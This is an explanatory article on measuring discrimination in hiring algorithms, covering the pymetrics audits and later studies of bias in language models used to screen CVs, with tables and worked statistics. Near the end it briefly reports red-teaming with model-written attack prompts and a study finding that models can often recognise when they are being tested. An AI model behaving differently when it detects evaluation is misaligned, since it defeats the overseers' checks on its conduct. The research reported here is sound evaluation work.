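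- The "bias group" is usually more than 10,000 earlier players who gave their race and sex in an optional survey, with equal shares from each group.

The model learns how the employees' play differs from the out group's. It then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and, by default, recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended about 58% of applicants. Some clients asked for finer grades, such as "highly recommended". The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants the model did not recommend as rejected.

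Pymetrics does not train the model on the bias group. Before release, a data scientist runs the model on this group and compares the selection rates of men and women and of five racial and ethnic groups. If any impact ratio is below 0.8, the software searches for a different combination of game measurements that passes. If it finds none, the company works with the client to redefine the role or choose other employees as examples. The company also said that it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed.

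### What the 2020 audit covered

The auditors were computer scientists at Northeastern University. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university and paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings, so that payment could not depend on the result. The auditors had the right to publish unfavourable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Christo Wilson, who led the team, signed an agreement not to work for a competitor and published it with the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*.

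The company gave the team its source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with a record of how a data scientist used it. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed projects, but only one of the seven came with its data. By comparison, pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned to run. They set out to answer five questions:

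| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe? | Yes, for both sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use demographic data as an input? | No, only the fairness check uses it |
| Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying manipulated data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Are there safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by staff? | Yes, a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist |
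| Does the way the company prepares its data undermine the check? | It affects groups differently, but not enough to change the result |

When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap in the data with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so this method affected them more. The auditors tried six other methods of filling the gaps in the test data, and the model they examined still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

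Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their audit had many exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule, and not to test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not examine models that the company had customised for particular clients, or whether the games predict performance at work.

The auditors also could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for any particular job, and they warned that the fairness check might be flawed if it did not. pymetrics supplied figures that offered some reassurance, such as players from 191 countries and models for jobs in 16 of the 23 major occupational groups. The auditors considered the remaining risk tolerable because the company said it would retest each model on real applicants. But the retesting was also outside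 the scope of the audit, so nobody independent had checked it.

### Pooled results and results for each position

Unlike the first auditors, Bommasani and colleagues had a record of the models' results for real applicants. pymetrics gave them data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto their findings.

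They first pooled all the applications, as the company's own researchers had done in an earlier study. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio was 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. They then tested each position separately for adverse impact if it had enough data, which required at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

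| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The widely quoted figure of 10.62% refers to 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not to a share of all 1,746 positions. At those 82 positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate that was on average about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group, a large gap that is well past the threshold for adverse impact. This average is calculated from the study's totals and weighted by the number of Black applications.

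A small example shows how pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs, and 200 people from each of two groups apply for each:

| | Group B selected | Group W selected | Group B's rate ÷ group W's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.33 |
| Finance | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

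The pooled rates are equal, but the finance model selects group B at half the rate of group W. The warehouse model also shows adverse impact, but against group W, whose rate is 0.75 times that of group B. Both gaps are statistically significant (z = 4.4). Group B's higher selection rate for warehouse jobs does not help a member of the group who wants to work in finance.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the research team, Sarah Bana describes a similar example as roughly the pattern they found. The published figures support a milder version. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so models rarely reversed the disparity as sharply as in the warehouse example. Mostly, positions with small gaps diluted those with large ones. Grouping positions by occupation was enough to hide nearly all of the adverse impact. Only one occupational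 group, architecture and engineering, had average ratios below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants), and it contained at most a dozen tested positions.

US guidelines on hiring tests call for employers to measure adverse impact job by job. The guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by an employer, but a vendor's total across 156 employers does not describe any actual hiring decision. Bommasani and colleagues call pooling results across employers "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete," reading of the guidelines. Pooling is still common, partly because New York City's audit rules appear to allow it.

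One such audit overlaps with the last year of the study's data. BABL AI, a commercial auditor, reviewed pymetrics's own calculations for applications made in 2022 and gave the company an overall "PASS" (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2023). The pooled impact ratios were 0.915 for Black and 0.917 for Asian applicants, close to those Bommasani and colleagues found for the whole period. BABL AI stated that it had not certified the model as free of bias and had not checked disparities by age, disability or other protected traits.

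The summary also contains an apparent error. One table lists 197,821 men, but the numbers of men in another table, which divides applicants by race and sex, add up to 237,416. The numbers and selection rates are consistent if someone swapped the labels "male" and "female" in one of the tables. The impact ratio for sex would still be 0.975, but men would have the lower selection rate.

### Applications and applicants

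The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87% of all the applications they submitted. Those applications came from 36,921 people, or 30.70% of Black applicants. The share of applicants is higher because some people applied to several positions, and they are counted if even one of those positions was among the 82.

Several accounts mix up these figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which the researchers wrote themselves, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants. HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* repeats the mistake. HR Dive correctly reports 26% of applications and 30% of applicants.

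Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations, equal to about 7% of all their applications, if the models had selected them at the same rate as the most selected group. This number measures the harm better than the two earlier percentages, neither of which is the share of Black applicants who lost an opportunity, since the models recommended many of the people who applied to these positions. The equivalent number for Asian applicants is 29,320, which is larger because many more of them applied. The total of about 40,800 lost recommendations is easy to confuse with the 39,986 applications from Black people to affected positions.

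The study also covered the combinations of race and sex that the 2020 audit had left out. Black women submitted 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and for Black men the figure was 35.4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants, because the researchers compared Black women with the combination that had the highest selection rate, which sets a higher standard. They considered the pattern similar to the one for race alone.

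### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing hundreds of positions, like checking thousands of subgroups, produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 39 of the 772 positions would be flagged even if the models had treated everyone alike. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of these false alarms, but not all.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from the p-value of each test, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in place k, out of m tests, the limit

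limit = (k ÷ m) × 0.05

The researcher then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. That result and all those above it in the list count as significant. With five positions, the calculation might look like this:

| Place in the list (k) | p-value | Limit | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
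| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to at most 5%. It is less strict than methods that try to prevent even one false alarm, which would miss many more real disparities. In the pymetrics data, it reduced the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. The evidence of a disparity against Hispanic applicants is therefore weak.

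The correction means that the evidence at the other 54 positions is too weak to be statistically significant when hundreds of tests are run, but those positions may still have treated Black applicants unfairly. A researcher measuring how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients needs the correction, while an employer with a single position doesn't, because it runs only one test. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, can choose which employers to investigate.

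The study can still produce false alarms because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and the highest of several rates is often highest partly by luck. This also helps explain why the average impact ratio for Black applicants across positions, 0.84, is lower than the pooled ratio of 0.90. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions. They received an average of nearly 490 applications from Black people, and a gap of 29 points in groups of that size is very unlikely to arise by chance.

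### Why both studies can be right

Wilson's team examined whether pymetrics's software applied a particular check to a particular set of earlier players, while Bommasani's team studied what happened to the people who applied. A model can pass the check and still show adverse impact among applicants, because an impact ratio depends on the people being compared as well as on the model.

Suppose a model recommends 70% of people who play boldly and 30% of those who play cautiously, whatever their race. In the bias group, half the players from each racial group are bold. Among the applicants for one job, a quarter of group B and three-quarters of group W are bold:

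| | Group B recommended | Group W recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias group | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Applicants for the job | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

The players in the bias group differ from the applicants, a possibility the 2020 auditors raised but could not investigate. Nobody has changed the model or made a mistake in the check.

Other explanations are possible. Some of the 82 positions may have used customised models, or models that pymetrics built before or well after the audit. The auditors also inspected only seven completed projects, and even a perfect inspection of those could not show how often the others went wrong.

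It is harder to explain why the company's later tests did not prevent the problem. According to documents quoted by Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics's written procedure was to test each combination of position and location separately, much as Bommasani and colleagues did. If staff had followed it with real applicants, they should have found many of the affected positions. Perhaps they did, and replaced the models. Those positions would still appear in Bommasani and colleagues' data because of their earlier applicants. It is also possible that the tests did not happen, or that they used fewer applicants at a time and so missed disparities that became clear over four years. Neither study examined the retesting, so the published evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

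The 2026 study is more relevant to an employer that wants to know whether its own hiring is fair, because it measures outcomes for each job. The 2020 audit is better evidence that the company had made a serious effort to avoid discrimination. Bana told Smith that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to accept an audit's findings at face value. In the same interview, Rishi Bommasani advised vendors to measure adverse impact for each model and employers to ask for the results before they buy.

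### Missing data and possible causes

Only 40.2% of applicants in the study reported their race, far below the rate of over 75% that pymetrics gave its auditors in 2020. This may be because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked the question. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to leave out positions with too little data. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the disparities could be larger or smaller than the study found if people who reported their race scored differently from those who did not.

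The study has no evidence of what caused the adverse impact. Bana guesses that the way people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game, for example, measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and Bana points out that someone living in poverty may regard risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The 2020 audit gives this guess some support. It compared the racial groups in pairs on each of the 64 measurements, and between 18% and 33% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, depending on the statistical test. A model with no data on race could still learn from those differences, particularly if the employees it learns from are mostly of one race. Bana suspects that many of the clients' workforces were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on those workforces.

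Neither study measured whether the games identify people who will do the job well. This matters legally as well as practically, because an employer can defend a practice that has adverse impact by showing that it is job-related. Bommasani and colleagues did not see whom the employers finally hired, and they could not tell whether pymetrics could have offered a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that served the employer about as well with a smaller disparity.

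The US standard may not apply to some of the positions. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. The most common city in the data was London. The results are best read as a uniform measure of disparity across the vendor's clients, not as a count of violations of US law.

The data end in December 2022, a few months after pymetrics was sold, so they do not show how the tool performs now. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, has not publicly answered the findings. It did not respond to requests for comment from the Financial Times (*AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*) or Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). The data agreement allowed the company to have the published study describe any efforts to fix the problems, but the study mentions none.

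Harver has told applicants that BABL AI audits the tool every year. Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary of the audit for applicants, claims that "this ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". The 2023 audit does not support a claim that broad. BABL AI limited the audit to New York City's bias audit requirement and stated that it was not meant to show compliance with any other law.

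pymetrics did allow outsiders to look, which few vendors do. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

### Rejection by every employer that uses the same vendor

The researchers were originally interested in algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. If the employers' decisions are closely related, someone rejected by one employer's model may have little chance with the others. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where a person is not recommended for any position they apply to.

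About 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The first figure is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, whereas only 522 applied to exactly ten. As a rough comparison, if each of four positions independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴). The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed rate.

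Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored the results of the games and reused them for 330 days, so a person who applied to several clients in that time was assessed on the same results. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one employer used, although few people applied to two employers with the same model. To check whether every model would reject some applicants, they had the company run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. But when the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of jobs, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

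It is less certain that sharing a vendor caused the excess. Some applicants may be weaker candidates for most jobs, in which case separate vendors would often reject the same people too. The study could not test this because it had no measure of applicants' ability. Its main comparison is with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so the fictional applicants varied much less in quality than real ones do.

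No employer could discover this pattern from its own records, whatever its cause, because those records cover only its own decisions. Testing for disparities between groups might not reveal it either, since the people every model rejects may not share a protected trait.

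## Language models, where each new test found bias the previous one missed

A pymetrics model receives a fixed set of numbers from a few games, so a tester knows in advance every input that can affect its output. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in ordinary text. Developers train it to predict the next word in a large body of writing, and employers can then use it to score or summarise a CV, or to draft a letter to the applicant. Any detail of the text may affect the answer, including details no tester thought to vary.

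Most tests of these models copy the correspondence experiment, in which economists send employers fictional applications that are identical except for the name. In a well-known experiment published in 2004, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). If changing only the name shifts a model's answers in one direction, the model is treating people differently because of race or sex, however small the gap. But this kind of test cannot find a disparity like the one at pymetrics, where applicants from different groups may really have played the games differently.

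### Names and stated demographics

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test for discrimination on Claude 2.0, made by their own company, Anthropic. They used a language model to generate situations in which someone might want a yes/no decision about a person, and kept 70 of them, from mortgages and work visas to parole. "Yes" was always the better answer for the person. One prompt describes a "30-year-old white female accountant" with glowing references but little experience, and asks whether the firm should offer her a job. Combining the 70 situations with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. A second version of the prompts stated the person's age but only implied race and gender through a name, such as Jalen Washington.

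The researchers recorded p, the probability the model assigned to "yes", and compared each group with 60-year-old white men:

score = average of ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] for the group − the same average for 60-year-old white men

A score of 0 means no difference. If the white men had a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1 would mean a 73% chance for the other group. The score uses a logarithm because when a model answers yes 95% of the time, there is little room for a gap in the raw percentages.

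Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects for race and non-binary gender were much weaker when prompts used names instead of stating these traits, and the difference for Black names was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts in six other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographics, removed most of the bias. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The model's decisions otherwise changed little.

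Most of the bias that Tamkin and colleagues found favoured disadvantaged groups, and a sentence or two added to the prompt nearly removed it, which could have reassured a developer. But they pointed out that they had used paragraph-long descriptions instead of CVs, had not examined combinations of race and gender, and had not investigated proxies other than names. Later tests covered these gaps and found bias in each.

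### Dialect, with no mention of race

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models react to race when the prompt never mentions it. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [the text] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with particular words. The results were similar when they used tweets that did not match in meaning.

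They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The models associated speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor and psychologist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence to life in prison in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

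GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated speakers of the dialect only with negative adjectives, such as "lazy". But when asked directly about African Americans, they gave only positive ones, such as "brilliant". A comparison with the older GPT-3 suggests that training with human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, improved mainly the answers that an ordinary bias test would check. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 this way, but not GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans improved from an average of 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while those for speakers of the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

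Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with errors added, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results. The study is weaker evidence about hiring, because employers mostly read CVs, not tweets, and may reasonably want standard English in some documents. But this doesn't justify a higher conviction rate.

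Newer models show the same contradiction. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran both kinds of test on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Change to the text | Question | Average change in "yes" answers | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black instead of White name | Is this person hireable? | +3.1 points | 19 of 19 |
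| Black instead of White name | Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 points | 18 of 19 |
| African American instead of standard English | Is this person hireable? | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |

The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because a name is a small part of a text while dialect runs throughout. The dialect test also used only 15 pairs of texts for hireability, but the direction was the same in every model. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the bias that is easiest for auditors to check. An audit that tested only how names affect hireability would have missed the other biases.

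The training data may also be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The bias may be worse when a model chooses between applicants, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when a model is given two texts together.

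### CV retrieval and combinations of race and sex

An employer with thousands of applications may want software to pick out the CVs that best match a job description before anyone reads them. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated this with three embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the software can rank CVs by how similar their lists are to the job description's.

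The prompt in this test is a job description with an instruction to find relevant CVs. The researchers used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put a name at the top of each CV. They used 20 first names each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each model and occupation, they selected the closest 10% of CVs and checked whether one group appeared significantly more often, for a total of 27 tests per comparison.

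| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Black men and white men | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of tests rather than applicants, so the last row means that white men did better in every test, not that the models rejected every Black man. The figures for race are best treated as approximate because they do not correspond to whole numbers out of 27.

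Among Black applicants, the models usually favoured women, but a tester who looked only at sex would have concluded that they favoured men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study, in which a GPT chat model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

Differences in how common the names are may account for some of the racial gap. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. An embedding model may handle rare names differently, whatever race they suggest. Applicants with the Black names would be worse off either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

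### Hiring prompts with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether Tamkin's remedy would work on chat models in prompts closer to those an employer might write. They gave each of 111 real information technology CVs names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was screening candidates and asked whether to interview this one, yes or no. The prompt always included one of four warnings against bias, one of them from Tamkin and colleagues.

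With this prompt, the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates was under 2 percentage points in the four open models the researchers tested. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from about 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and similar but generally smaller gaps favoured women.

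The added details also made the models more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the basic prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and accepting nearly everyone leaves less room for a gap between groups. This explains only part of the change. By a rough calculation on the scale Tamkin and colleagues used, a preference that produces an 11-point gap at a 40% acceptance rate would produce a gap of about 5 points at 87%, which is more than the basic test found. The practical difference is large either way. If the two groups' acceptance rates are equally far above and below 40%, White candidates have an impact ratio of about 0.76 with the realistic prompt, which fails the four-fifths rule, compared with about 0.98 with the basic prompt.

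Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". To test whether the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, Karvonen and Marks deleted it, but the bias remained about the same size.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, and it never gave race or gender as a reason. It accepted Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and an engineering degree, but rejected Todd Baker, whose CV was otherwise identical, on the grounds that his background was mostly in government and the military. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object.

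Deleting names would not solve the problem, because models also reacted to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal calculations. At each step, a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, v. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and White people to find the direction, u, in which they differ, and did the same for gender. They then moved every list to the midpoint between the two groups, b:

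new v = v − [(v · u) − b] × u

Here v · u measures how far the list lies along that direction. The rest of the list stays as it was, so the model keeps most of its other information. In the open models, the method reduced the bias to under 2.5 points in every setting and usually to under 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

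### What tests of newer models found in 2026

Gao and colleagues used a name-swap test to compare models released between 2023 and 2026. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The prompt asked the model to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word whether the applicant should get a phone interview. Most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because both applicants get the same answer. The significance test therefore uses only the split pairs, where b is the number in which only the White applicant got a yes and c the number in which only the Black applicant did:

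χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² is about 186. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants. No later model significantly favoured White applicants or men.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
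| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points for Black names | 0.18 points for women* |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

*Not significant after correction for the number of models tested.

Gao and colleagues suggest that training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. The evidence for the second step is thin because it comes from OpenAI's models, while other recent models, such as Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.1, still favoured Black applicants. The study also used one short prompt that didn't describe the company's culture, and a similar prompt had hidden the bias that Karvonen and Marks found.

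*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored women higher than men with the same CV in a Japanese hiring setting. Telling the models to be neutral about gender did not fix this. In GPT-4o, it reduced the standardised effect only from 0.38 to 0.29.

Other 2026 tests found bias against the groups that models had favoured in the name-swap tests. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. In one example, the same human resources administrator applies as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference was $899. The suggested jobs differed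 much less, though models suggested management slightly more often for men.

The adjectives make this result harder to interpret, since a model might suggest a higher salary for a "technical" candidate of either gender. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical adjectives. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the suggested salary in three of four models when the models acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. Where the researchers could detect an effect of these details, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. A model might therefore favour women when it chooses whom to interview and men when it suggests salaries, and a test of only one of these outputs would miss the bias in the other.

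The wording of an employer's job advertisement can also affect a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download on the same task with differently worded advertisements. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness lowered female candidates' scores, and coded language that hinted at exclusion lowered non-White candidates' scores. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the largest possible, the effects were 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates. A vendor that tests its model only on neutral advertisements could not know how it would behave with a particular client's advertisements.

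As of late 2026, newer models no longer show earlier models' preference for White and male names in simple hiring prompts, and the remaining gaps are mostly a few points in the other direction. Tests involving dialect, salary estimates and the wording of advertisements still show disparities against Black people or women, so the results do not establish that the models are fair overall. None of the studies described here tested the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

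### Four reasons a passed test can mislead

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains why such contradictions are likely. It describes four difficulties with testing generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and illustrates each with an experiment.

**A model may inform a decision that someone else makes.** Selection rates are easy to compare when a model answers yes or no, but an employer may only ask it to summarise CVs for a manager. Zollo and colleagues generated 250 CVs for social workers and gave each one a White, Black, Asian and Hispanic name. Five small models summarised them, and the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how closely a text matches a reference summary. The scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, so all five models looked fair, and Llama-2-7B had the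 best average. Another language model then read the summaries and chose whom to interview, in place of the manager. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White candidates at a rate 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same CVs. With summaries by Gemma-2-2B, which had scored only slightly lower, the largest gap was under 2%.

The bias seems to have come mainly from the summaries. When Llama-2-7B summarised the CVs without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the simulated manager was much less biased. In one example from another model, Qwen-2, the summary for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and the one for "Diego Hernandez" was 733. Hernandez's summary had the better ROUGE score, but only Harris got an interview. Measures suited to the task, such as the length and tone of the summaries and whether they mentioned reliability, would have pointed to Gemma-2-2B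 as the fairer choice. Real managers might react differently from a simulated one, so the experiment is better evidence of how a test can fail than of how often that happens.

Most tests ask a chatbot one question and score the answer, but real users have longer conversations. In a test that tried to provoke offensive statements about gay people, the smaller of two Gemma models looked worse when the provocation came first, but the larger one was worse when it came after several ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health.

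**Results depend on how the test is run.** In red teaming, testers attack a model with prompts designed to make it misbehave, and they often use another model to write the prompts. Zollo and colleagues used seven models to write attacks meant to provoke sexist answers from four chatbots. Llama3-8B was the worst of the four overall, but a developer using only Mistral-7B's attacks would have ranked Llama3-8B the best.

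Even the layout of the questions can change a fairness test's result. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Tang, Truong and colleagues gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions from two established fairness tests. They presented the answer choices in 11 formats, such as letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the explanation. They ran each of the 22 resulting versions five times. In one test, GLM 4.7 Flash's score for sexual-orientation bias ranged from −0.145 to +0.005, where 0 is unbiased, so the model showed a clear bias in some versions and almost none in others. The models' rankings also changed drastically.

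Tang and colleagues state that the format accounts for most of the variation in scores, with a median share between 55% and 90% depending on the measure. These figures are less dramatic than they sound because the share was calculated separately for each model and topic, so it compares the effect of the format only with the random variation between repeated runs. Even if the format had no effect, the share would still be about 19% on average. The changes in ranking are better evidence that a single format is not enough.

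**After release, some systems let users adjust settings that affect the output.** Zollo and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, draw women from four ethnic groups while they varied a setting for how strongly it kept to familiar images. At 3, a classifier rated the images of each group about equally for sexualised content. From 7 upwards, it rated those of Latina women far higher than the rest. A developer who had tested only the lower setting would have missed the difference.

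Recent models can also often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models had to tell test transcripts from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A pass may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test, although the study did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

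### D-hacking

When results depend this much on the test, a developer can end up reporting only the result that makes its model look fair. Black, Gillis and Hall call this discrimination hacking in their 2024 paper *D-Hacking*, after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. It can happen without bad intentions, because a developer that compares many models and keeps the one with the smallest disparity will partly be selecting a model that scored well by chance. US discrimination law encourages such comparisons because one legal question is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

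Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem in ordinary predictive models, not language models. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to equalise approval rates for men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time with a new random split between training and test data.

| Type of model | Average gap in approval rates over ten divisions | Gap on the division where logistic regression did best |
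|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
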